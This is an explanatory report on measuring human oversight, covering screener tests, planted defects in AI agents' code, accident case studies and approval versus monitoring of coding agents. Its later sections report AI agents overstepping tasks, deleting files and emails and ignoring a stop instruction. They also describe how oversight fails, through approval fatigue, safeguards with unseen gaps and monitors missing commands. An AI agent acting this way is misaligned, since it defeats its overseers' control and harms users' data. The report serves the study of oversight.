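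In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They first asked how many threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. Reaching 0.7 took 93 projected threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. More were needed later because most screeners were by then detecting nearly all the threats, so their scores differed little. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. In the last half-year that would have taken 324 threats per screener, and 82 per cent of screeners had seen fewer.

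They then compared these scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent better odds of finding the item, which shows that the scores predict performance with real items. But screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that someone would find 90 per cent of real bombs.

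Unrealistic images may explain part of the gap. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and the screeners judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no smuggler would leave it. If screeners learn to look for such oddities, they are practising a different skill from the one they need to find real threats.

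The airport's data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate. Its machines counted how often screeners rejected bags without a projected threat, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate *d*′. The rise in detection over the four years could reflect better skill, familiarity with the images or a greater readiness to reject bags.

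The timing of tests also matters. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which detection of projected threats began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. An employer who ran every test at the start of a shift would miss this decline.

### Planted errors in an AI agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, used the same method with 36 people who supervised an AI agent writing short programs. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct. In another third it failed an automatic check, which told the person what was wrong. In the remaining third it passed the check but contained a silent defect. One such program totalled a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance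 came to zero.

Participants corrected 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. The researchers traced where the other attempts failed.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

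Participants corrected the other two defects without passing through all of these stages. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own code. A log of their activity would have shown checking in 92 per cent of the tasks.

Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). Confidence was a poor guide to effective oversight. In 79 per cent of the tasks where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who fixed the defect spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that scored overseers by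 their keystrokes could easily give higher scores to those who missed the defect. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures, and eye movements did so unreliably.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. A person tended to rate herself higher on the task where she caught the defect than on the one where she missed it. An overseer could therefore use her ratings to decide which of her own reviews to repeat, but an employer could not use them to judge which overseer was more thorough.

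The test result depends heavily on the choice of planted defects. Participants corrected 75 per cent of the defects in the billing task and 8 per cent in another task. An organisation could therefore make its overseers look excellent or useless by choosing which defects to plant. It should plant errors that the system has made or could plausibly make, and publish how it chose them.

### Does testing change what people do?

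In the same experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks and then corrected 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. One had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". The improvement may partly reflect practice, but people who know that someone is planting errors also have a reason to look harder.

The effect may not last. People corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so the figures are only suggestive, but they fit the older finding that reliable machines make people less watchful.

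A one-off drill is therefore likely to overstate a person's control, especially if she has heard that it is coming. A permanent programme has less of this problem. If screeners are more alert because any bag might contain a fake bomb, they are more alert for real bombs too, and the programme measures them as they normally work. If an airport stopped projecting threats, it could not assume that the old scores still applied.

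Seeded faults can also lead to bad habits. Buser and colleagues warn that when the machine reports that a bag contains no projected threat, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. They recommend adding frequent covert tests, partly because these also cover hand searches.

Many tests that use planted faults cover only the first steps of an intervention. Pressing a button to flag a suspicious bag has little consequence for the screener, whereas stopping a production line may lose the overseer's employer a day's output. To learn whether an overseer would stop the line, the employer has to run some drills in which she doesn't know that the fault is planted and has to give the order herself. The organisers can route the order to themselves instead of the machinery. They also need a way to withdraw the fault if she misses it, since a planted error in a benefit claim could otherwise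 cost someone a month's income.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose an employer wants to show that an overseer corrects at least 95 per cent of a certain kind of fault. If her true success rate were exactly 95 per cent, her chance of succeeding *n* times in a row would be 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. After 10 tests that is still 60 per cent, so ten successes prove little. It first drops below 5 per cent at the fifty-ninth test:

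0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The employer therefore needs 59 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is at least 95 per cent. Showing a rate of at least 90 per cent requires 29 successes in a row, and showing at least 99 per cent requires 299.

Good overseers will often fail such a test. Someone whose true rate is 98 per cent has only a 30 per cent chance of getting through 59 tests without a miss. The employer can allow for this by running more tests. Reaching the same conclusion takes 93 tests if the overseer misses one, and 124 if the overseer misses two.

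Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied saw an average of 345 projected threats each per half-year, so each reached 59 in about a month. A plant overseer who has one drill a month would need almost five years to reach 59, and her skill could change in that time. The employer could instead give 59 overseers one drill each, but that would measure the group's average performance and show very little about any one overseer.

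The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the faults she will face. Fifty-nine successes with stuck valves are no evidence that she can handle faulty sensors, and covering ten kinds of fault would take 590 tests. Few employers can afford that many in a full simulator, so it makes sense to use most of the tests for the faults that would do the most harm.

### Scoring control as a whole

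*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure control in three parts: whether people feel in control (subjective), whether decisions follow official guidelines (normative) and whether they follow the person's own values (moral). In the study, 21 people without medical training played a doctor who allocates scarce hospital beds in a pandemic. They worked first alone, then with an agent that gave advice, one that took some of the patients, and one that decided every case from instructions they had given it beforehand.

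Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that their measures could detect effects of these arrangements, but only normative control, one of the three kinds, differed significantly. The 21 participants did not report significantly less control when the agent made every decision, although an experiment that small could have missed a real difference. Scores for moral control were close to zero throughout, and the researchers suspect that their method of eliciting people's values did not work.

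The normative measure has a different problem, because compliance with the guidelines reflects the quality of decisions and not who controls them. Compliance was lowest when people worked alone and made every decision themselves, although lack of practice may explain this, since everyone worked alone first. The researchers acknowledge that a system can follow the rules by coincidence, without anyone's control.

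*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a single score for a state's control over the autonomous cyber weapons it deploys. The score is a weighted sum of how well the state understands the system, how well it can predict, override and audit it, and how much time it has to intervene. The paper also sets a minimum, the lowest score at which a system could still meet two requirements of the law of war. Any system that scores lower must violate at least one of them.

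A system above the minimum may violate one too, because a weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses. With equal weights, a weapon that scores 0 for its missing override and 1 on the other four criteria gets 0.8, the same as a weapon that scores 0.8 on all five, even though nobody could stop the first one. Multiplying the scores would avoid this, since a zero for the override would make the total zero. It would also fit the way an intervention works, as a chain of steps in which no later step can make up for a failed one. Auditing would have to stay outside the product because it comes after the event.

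Specialists who met at Dagstuhl in Germany in 2025 proposed measuring the organisation, the overseers, the AI system, the supporting tools and the interventions separately. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report these proposals in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. One of the most informative is to compare the system's performance with and without oversight. If software makes 10 wrong decisions in every 100 alone and 6 with an overseer, she reduces the errors by four. If it makes 11 with her, she is doing harm, however attentive she looks.

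This comparison measures what oversight is meant to achieve, but everyday cases dominate the result. Whether or not an overseer improves ordinary decisions, they might prevent a disaster or be helpless in a rare emergency. The employer therefore also needs to test emergencies with seeded faults, and should report those results separately, with the number of tests for each. A regulator can learn far more from "corrected 57 of 59 stuck valves and 3 of 10 faulty sensors" than from a control score of 0.85.

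## How is control lost in large systems of people and machines?

A drill usually tests one overseer on one fault. In the accidents below, the people at the controls depended on sensors, colleagues, other machines and decisions that managers or regulators had made long before. Several of these failed together, often because one failure caused the next.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in control. The less experienced one was flying and also standing in for the captain, a role the captain had given him only implicitly. The following timeline comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators.

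- **2:10:05.** The autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The copilot took over and raised the nose.
- **2:10:16.** His colleague said that they had lost the speeds. Neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed.
- **2:10:51.** A stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose.) The copilot added thrust and kept raising the nose.
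- **2:11:37.** His colleague took the controls. The copilot took them back almost at once without saying so.
- **2:11:42.** The captain returned. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- **2:14:28.** The aircraft hit the sea.

The airspeed readings were initially wrong for about a minute, and the pilots took less time than that to fly the aircraft outside its safe limits. Their ability failed first, as neither copilot had practised manual flying or the airspeed procedure at high altitude. The BEA concludes that their initial failure to control the flight path also made it impossible for them to understand what was happening. The climb they had caused added to the confusing readings, and they stopped working as a team as they lost track of the situation.

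The pilots may have dismissed the stall warning because two brief warnings at the start had seemed false. The warning's design made matters worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data that triggered the warning, so it stopped even though the plane was in a deep stall. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

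Some of the decisions that mattered were made well before the flight. Europe's aviation regulator had examined earlier cases of iced probes and confirmed they were serious, but decided not to require airlines to replace the probes. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace them anyway, and Air France modified its first aircraft the day before this flight.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, includes a record of the last few seconds before the crash.

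| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Looking down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassified her repeatedly as "other", a vehicle or a bicycle | Still looking down for most of this time |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
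| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her movement, so it never detected that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

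The operator had enough time to stop. At 44 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as police found possible on that road needs about 51 metres to stop. At that speed, the car would cover 51 metres in 2.6 seconds. The pedestrian had been in plain view for at least 5.6 seconds, so the operator could have looked away for the first three and still stopped.

The operator seems to have first trusted the car too much and then lost awareness of the road. By the time she looked up, she had no time left to react. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and on this trip her phone was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

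Uber had removed safeguards that might have compensated. Its system switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever it was driving. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, the company had gone from two people in each car to one. A camera pointed at the operator, and managers said they checked the videos at random, but Uber could not document how often. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of such tests.

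### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, and 346 people died. Each plane had two pilots who were supposed to be in control. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, summarise what happened. Boeing had added a new automatic control system, with poor testing and too little attention to the people who would use it. Sensors associated with the system then failed in flight, and the pilots, who did not understand the system or know it was there, did not manage to intervene.

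Awareness therefore failed first. The pilots in the first crash could not have had mode awareness, because they had never heard of the system. Boeing told airlines about it before the second crash, but hearing about a system does not give pilots practice in responding to it, so the second crew's problem may have been ability more than awareness.

### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile, which the batteries were there to stop, and the other as a radar-homing missile, which they could shoot down in self-defense. The crews were supposed to catch such mistakes. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the crew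 that fired on the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide.

According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, and found that the air defence crew had followed procedures. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that links between air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The crews' first problem was therefore a lack of awareness, because they had little to check the software against. Their training had also taught them to trust it.

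That training suited a heavy missile attack. In this war, though, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its targets would have been friendly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies.

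### What failed first, and what followed

| Case | Failed first | Followed | Decided earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Ability | Awareness, teamwork | No high-altitude practice; new probes optional |
| Uber | Trust | Awareness, time | Backup braking off; one operator |
| 737 MAX | Awareness | Ability | Poor testing; pilots not told |
| Patriot | Awareness | Trust, time | Automatic operation; training to trust software |

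All of these operators had formal authority to intervene, so a rule that a human must always have the final say would have changed little. Authority was unclear only on Air France 447, where the more experienced copilot took the controls from the man standing in for the captain and lost them again within moments.

A shortage of time was not usually the original problem either. Uber's operator ran out of time because she was not looking. The Air France crew had more than four minutes but did not work out what was wrong. The Patriot crew came closest to having too little time, but its 60 seconds might have been enough if another radar or a headquarters had been able to help identify the aircraft.

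Which failure came first is partly a matter of interpretation. One could say that awareness failed first on Air France 447, since the autopilot's disconnection took the pilots completely by surprise. The interpretation affects which remedy seems right, but the copilot probably needed both better displays to show him why the autopilot had disconnected and practice at flying by hand, since neither would have fixed both problems.

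### How the whole fails while the parts seem sound

When responsibility is split, each person can end up waiting for another to act, as happened in air traffic control after Air France 447 disappeared. The Brazilian controller expected his counterpart in Senegal to call if the aircraft failed to arrive, while the controller in Senegal was waiting to hear from the next control centre, in Cape Verde. About six hours passed between the crew's last expected message and the first alert. The delay did not cause the crash, but it would have held up the rescue of any survivors.

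Automated systems can also interfere with each other. Volvo and Uber considered their two braking systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Switching one system off was a sensible response to this conflict, as the one-second pause was to false alarms. With both measures in place, however, the car could detect an emergency and still not respond unless the operator acted.

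Safeguards are much weaker than they look if they all rely on the same person. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in 1,000. If all three work only when the operator is attentive, and she is inattentive one time in ten, they will fail together at least one time in ten.

Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to who has it and at what level. The Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did damage. The army had control when judged by the goal of stopping missiles, but not by the goal of getting its own side's aircraft home, and a battery pursuing the first goal was undermining the second.

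A system can also fail as a whole when its operators are overloaded. On Air France 447, one copilot read out the warning messages in a disorganised way while the other struggled to fly. Each message was accurate, but none plainly indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed. Calvert and colleagues report that operators of systems that hold ships in position describe their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", because many alarms sound at once when something goes wrong.

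Slow changes are harder to notice because nobody chooses the end result. Radio contact over the Atlantic failed so often that controllers came to treat silence as normal. Crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly not used the airspeed procedure, and the BEA found that neither the airline nor anyone else had noticed and corrected this. French inspectors checked only about one Air France flight in 4,000, compared with one in 1,000 at smaller airlines, and crews generally behaved well when they knew an inspector was watching. The inspectors had made no specific comments to Air France about weak crews, although the airline's own safety review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills.

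### Charting an episode

A timeline records what people did, but it can hide what they needed to decide and didn't. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, and automated systems, propose a chart that makes such gaps easier to find. Their Joint Control Framework starts by listing the processes and the people or machines that control them. The analyst then draws six horizontal lines, rather like a musical score, with time running from left to right. The lines stand for levels of thought:

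- 6, frames: what kind of situation this is
- 5, effects: what the whole activity is meant to achieve
- 4, values: trade-offs and overall measures, such as how congested the airspace is
- 3, generic: standard plans and procedures
- 2, implementations: how to carry out a plan here and now
- 1, physical: particular objects, readings and movements

The analyst marks points on these lines where someone can perceive something, decide something or act. Trouble is more likely when a decision is made many levels above the information it needs. In one of Lundberg and Johansson's examples, an air traffic controller checks an aircraft's position on the radar (perception, level 1) and judges that it is ready to land (decision, level 6). In another, a controller of city drones sees congestion on a heat map and sets a limit on it, all at level 4. Without the heat map, she would have to work out the congestion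 from the positions of individual drones.

Part of Air France 447 might look like this, written as a table:

| Time | Level | Point |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 1 | Perception: the autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:05 | 1 | Action: the copilot raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | 1 | Perception: the speeds are missing |
| Needed, not made | 6 | Decision: only the airspeed readings have failed |
| Needed, not made | 3 | Decision: use the unreliable-airspeed procedure |
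| 2:10:51 | 1 | Perception: the stall warning sounds |
| Needed, not made | 6 | Decision: the aircraft is stalling |
| 2:10:51 onwards | 1 | Action: the copilot keeps raising the nose |

Everything the pilots are known to have done is on the lowest line of the chart, and the missing decisions are all higher up. The copilot was performing control vigorously but no longer had it. One remedy would be an "airspeeds disagree" message, which would have given the crew information much closer to the level of the first missing decision.

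The chart depends on the analyst's judgement. A cockpit recording doesn't capture what pilots conclude silently, so the analyst has to infer which decisions were absent. Lundberg and Johansson had not yet tested the framework through a complete design project or compared the effort it takes with that of other methods. The framework helps analysts ask better questions about an accident, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents accidents.

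### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. David Abbink, who advocates shared control in cars, says in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) that people end up in this position when engineers automate whatever they can and leave the user to handle the rest.

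The public seems to blame such people anyway. Abbink describes simulation studies in which people held a driver responsible even when they knew the driver could not reasonably have prevented the accident. Better information about the machine may therefore not be enough to protect its operators from unfair blame.

The opposite worry is that blaming "the system" excuses everyone. Calvert and colleagues discuss what Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci call a culpability gap, in which nobody can legitimately be blamed for what an automated system did. Managers can benefit from this as much as operators. Attributing a crash to a poor safety culture, for example, can excuse the person who decided to switch off the backup brakes.

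French courts have reached opposite verdicts on the crash of Air France 447. In 2023 a court cleared Airbus and Air France, finding that they had been imprudent but that there was no indisputable causal link between their imprudence and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that on 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies said they would appeal. Each was fined the maximum of €225,000, a little under €1,000 for each person who died. The judgment is the reverse of a moral crumple zone because it places none of the blame on the pilots, but such a small fine gives a large company little financial reason to change.

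The Uber case looks only partly like a moral crumple zone, because the operator did have control when the trip began. She had the skill, the view and the time, and she broke a rule against using a phone. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Streetsblog SF (2019) reports that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber or its officials.

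One can test such cases by imagining another competent person in the same position. No one could have expected pilots to counter a system that Boeing had not told them about. An attentive person could have stopped Uber's car, but an employer who puts people alone in a self-driving car night after night should expect some of them to stop paying attention. So the operator deserves some blame for using her phone, and Uber deserves blame for relying entirely on her. Blaming one party does not reduce the other's blame, and much of the dispute goes away once both sides accept this.

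### What organisations can change

The single remedy with the best evidence is keeping the backup brakes on in Uber's car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its braking system switched on. With no help from a driver, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real car might have avoided her less often. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving, which suggests that engineers could have solved the incompatibility earlier. Uber also changed its software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it.

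The Defense Science Board's recommendations for the Patriot were to repair the identification system, improve links between air defence systems, give operators more control and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. More operator control is the least convincing of these on its own, because a crew with a minute to decide and no independent information may simply agree with the software. A corridor protects an aircraft even if its transponder is broken, as long as the aircraft stays inside it and the battery's crew knows where the corridor is. The board also acknowledged that heavy missile attacks call for automatic operation, so an army needs a way to switch between automatic and operator control as conditions change.

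Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence, argue that supervising an automated system is a different job from operating one, and that the army should design systems and select and train crews accordingly. This is reasonable, since supervision brings both lost awareness and skill decay. But they also say that nobody yet understands the supervisor's job in air defence well, so the army will have to describe that job before it can train people for it properly.

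When responsibility is split, two controllers can each assume that the other will raise the alarm. Their employers can address this by making the alarm automatic unless one of them confirms that the aircraft has arrived. A working data link would have done more on Air France 447. The BEA found that it would have alerted a controller to the loss of altitude, although nobody on the ground could have flown the aircraft. To catch slow changes, an organisation can require someone to review the whole arrangement whenever it removes a safeguard, and to ask what the remaining safeguards have in common. At Uber, such a review would have shown that nearly everything depended on one person's attention.

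Evidence for broader programmes is weaker. Calvert and colleagues credit aviation's low accident rate, about one per million flights, to gradual automation, systematic incident reporting, regular training and support from control centres. They report that unmanned aircraft, which developed outside the regular aviation industry, have had roughly 100 times the accident rate of piloted general aircraft, and that poor control design was the main root cause. But the aircraft and their missions also differ, and airlines adopted all these practices together, so nobody can say how much each one contributes.

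Removing people altogether also carries risks. Calvert and colleagues describe a review of what would have happened in 100 shipping accidents if the ships had been autonomous. Groundings would probably have been less frequent, but the consequences of a grounding or a fire would probably have been worse because nobody would have been on board to respond.

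## Do people control AI agents better by approving each step or by watching and interrupting?

The crews in these accidents supervised machines that flew, drove or fired missiles. An AI agent can take a much wider range of actions. It is an AI model connected to tools, so it can run programs, change files and send messages as well as write text. If a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a website, it may read a dozen files, edit three of them, run a test, read the error message and try again, choosing each step itself.

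The developer can oversee this work by approval or by monitoring. Under approval, the agent pauses before each command or file change and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally worked this way by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that approving each step means "a lot of clicking" and that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Under monitoring, the developer lets the agent run, watches what it does and interrupts if something looks wrong.

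Someone who approves 200 actions performs control 200 times, while someone who lets the agent run may perform it once or not at all. But the advantage of approval is that it comes before the action. If an agent acts every three seconds and its overseer needs 12 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, the agent will take about four more actions after the mistake. Requiring her approval would have prevented the mistake only if she had refused that request.

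### How carefully do people approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous ever ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests after seeing many of them, although those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

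Anthropic put the same commands through an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. People refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so requiring a person's approval as well would have stopped 943 in total.

The company was making a case for its own product, since the check became the default for most subscribers a week later. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people may read more carefully when a mistake could delete their work. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in this experiment. Simon Willison, a software blogger, accepts that automated review is better than constant confirmation but notes that it still let 11 per cent of the commands through.

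In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that they approve without checking, because most commands are harmless. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Some people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but they have to read it to know that.

Approval worked better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions on a day of travel. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. A second group, who decided only the ten actions that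 an AI model passed on to them, blocked 53.9 per cent.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40 per cent of overreaching actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. People in all three groups reported a high level of control, so their sense of control did not indicate who was better protected.

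Several differences could explain why these people refused so much more often than the paid testers. They answered 18 requests at most, the requests described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Among people who approved every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and they may have been glad that it offered.

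Outside experiments, approval requests often give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the user approved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

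*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline instead of growing trust. A product that asks for approval less often because its user always says yes could be treating fatigue as a preference for fewer requests.

### Do experienced users watch instead?

If people read approval requests this poorly, they may lose little by giving them up, provided that they watch the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that many of them do. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends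 when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

Anthropic infers that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. It concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which is close to the definition of having control. But its figures measure how often people intervened, and other explanations fit them too.

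One is that experienced users' turns contain more actions. In the invented example below, the experienced user interrupts more often per turn but less often per action.

| Invented example | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 100 | 100 |
| Actions per turn | 5 | 15 |
| Total actions | 500 | 1,500 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| Interruptions per 100 actions | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mistakes, if 1 action in 50 is wrong | 10 | 30 |
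| Mistakes caught, if every interruption catches one | 50% | 30% |

Claude Code's median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but that figure covers all users, and experienced ones may well set it longer tasks.

The users who stay may also differ from those who leave. Suppose half of new users interrupt 2 per cent of turns and the other half interrupt 8 per cent, for an average of 5 per cent. If the first half stop using the product, the average rises to 8 per cent, although nobody has changed how they work.

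Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than detecting an error. The most common reason, at 32 per cent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7 per cent because the user already had enough help, and 5 per cent because the user had changed the requirements. These categories come from Claude's own reading of the sessions. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

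Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and could compare different habits in the same person. Fifty-seven per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than the others. Only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did.

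Developers who closely reviewed the finished code were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing code and checking actions protect against different problems, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

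These self-reports come from a sample that does not represent all developers, and they don't show how well anyone watched. They do count against the idea that people who grant agents autonomy make up for it by checking more closely elsewhere. To settle whether monitoring beats approval, researchers would have to plant the same mistakes in the work of people using each style and count how many those people stopped before they caused harm, which none of these studies did.

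### What the overseer cannot see

A person watching an agent has to know which dangers its safeguards cover and which are left to her. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) used public reports to reconstruct 30 incidents with three coding agents. In 17 of them, a safeguard worked as designed, but the person could not see what it covered and expected protection it did not provide. For example, a rule might apply when the agent opened a file in one way but not in another.

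In five more incidents, the person did not know that the agent could do such a thing, and in another five, the person relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it. Yan's earlier paper on permissions describes a well-known case of the latter. A safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails and did not stop when she told it to. A safeguard that the person had understood correctly failed in only three of the 30 incidents.

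| When the person noticed | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before the action began | 0 |
| During the action | 9 |
| After the action, but before further effects | 5 |
| After damage had occurred | 16 |

Noticing a problem was often not enough to contain it. People's interventions contained the problem fully in six incidents, partly in eight, and failed in another eight. In the rest, nobody intervened or the result was unclear from the report.

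Yan did all the coding alone, with no check for consistency, and deliberately chose well-documented incidents, several of which shared a technical cause. The zero in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Yan included only incidents in which the agent had done something with real consequences. Cases in which a developer spotted a problem in advance and prevented it could not appear in the sample, so the counts can't show how often monitoring fails.

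These incidents help show how human oversight fails. An attentive person can miss a problem because she believes a safeguard is dealing with it. In most of the incidents, showing people what the existing safeguard covered would have helped more than strengthening it.

### One person, several agents

Developers now often run several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who did so regularly and found that they typically ran three at a time. They then built a tool that helps people plan the work and shows on a dashboard which agents are waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers tried it in short coding tasks. With the tool, they completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute, and the average number of agents they ran at their busiest moment rose from 2.3 to 3.3.

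However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A study this small could have missed a modest gain, but the result makes sense, because someone who knows that an agent has finished still has to read its work to know whether it is right.

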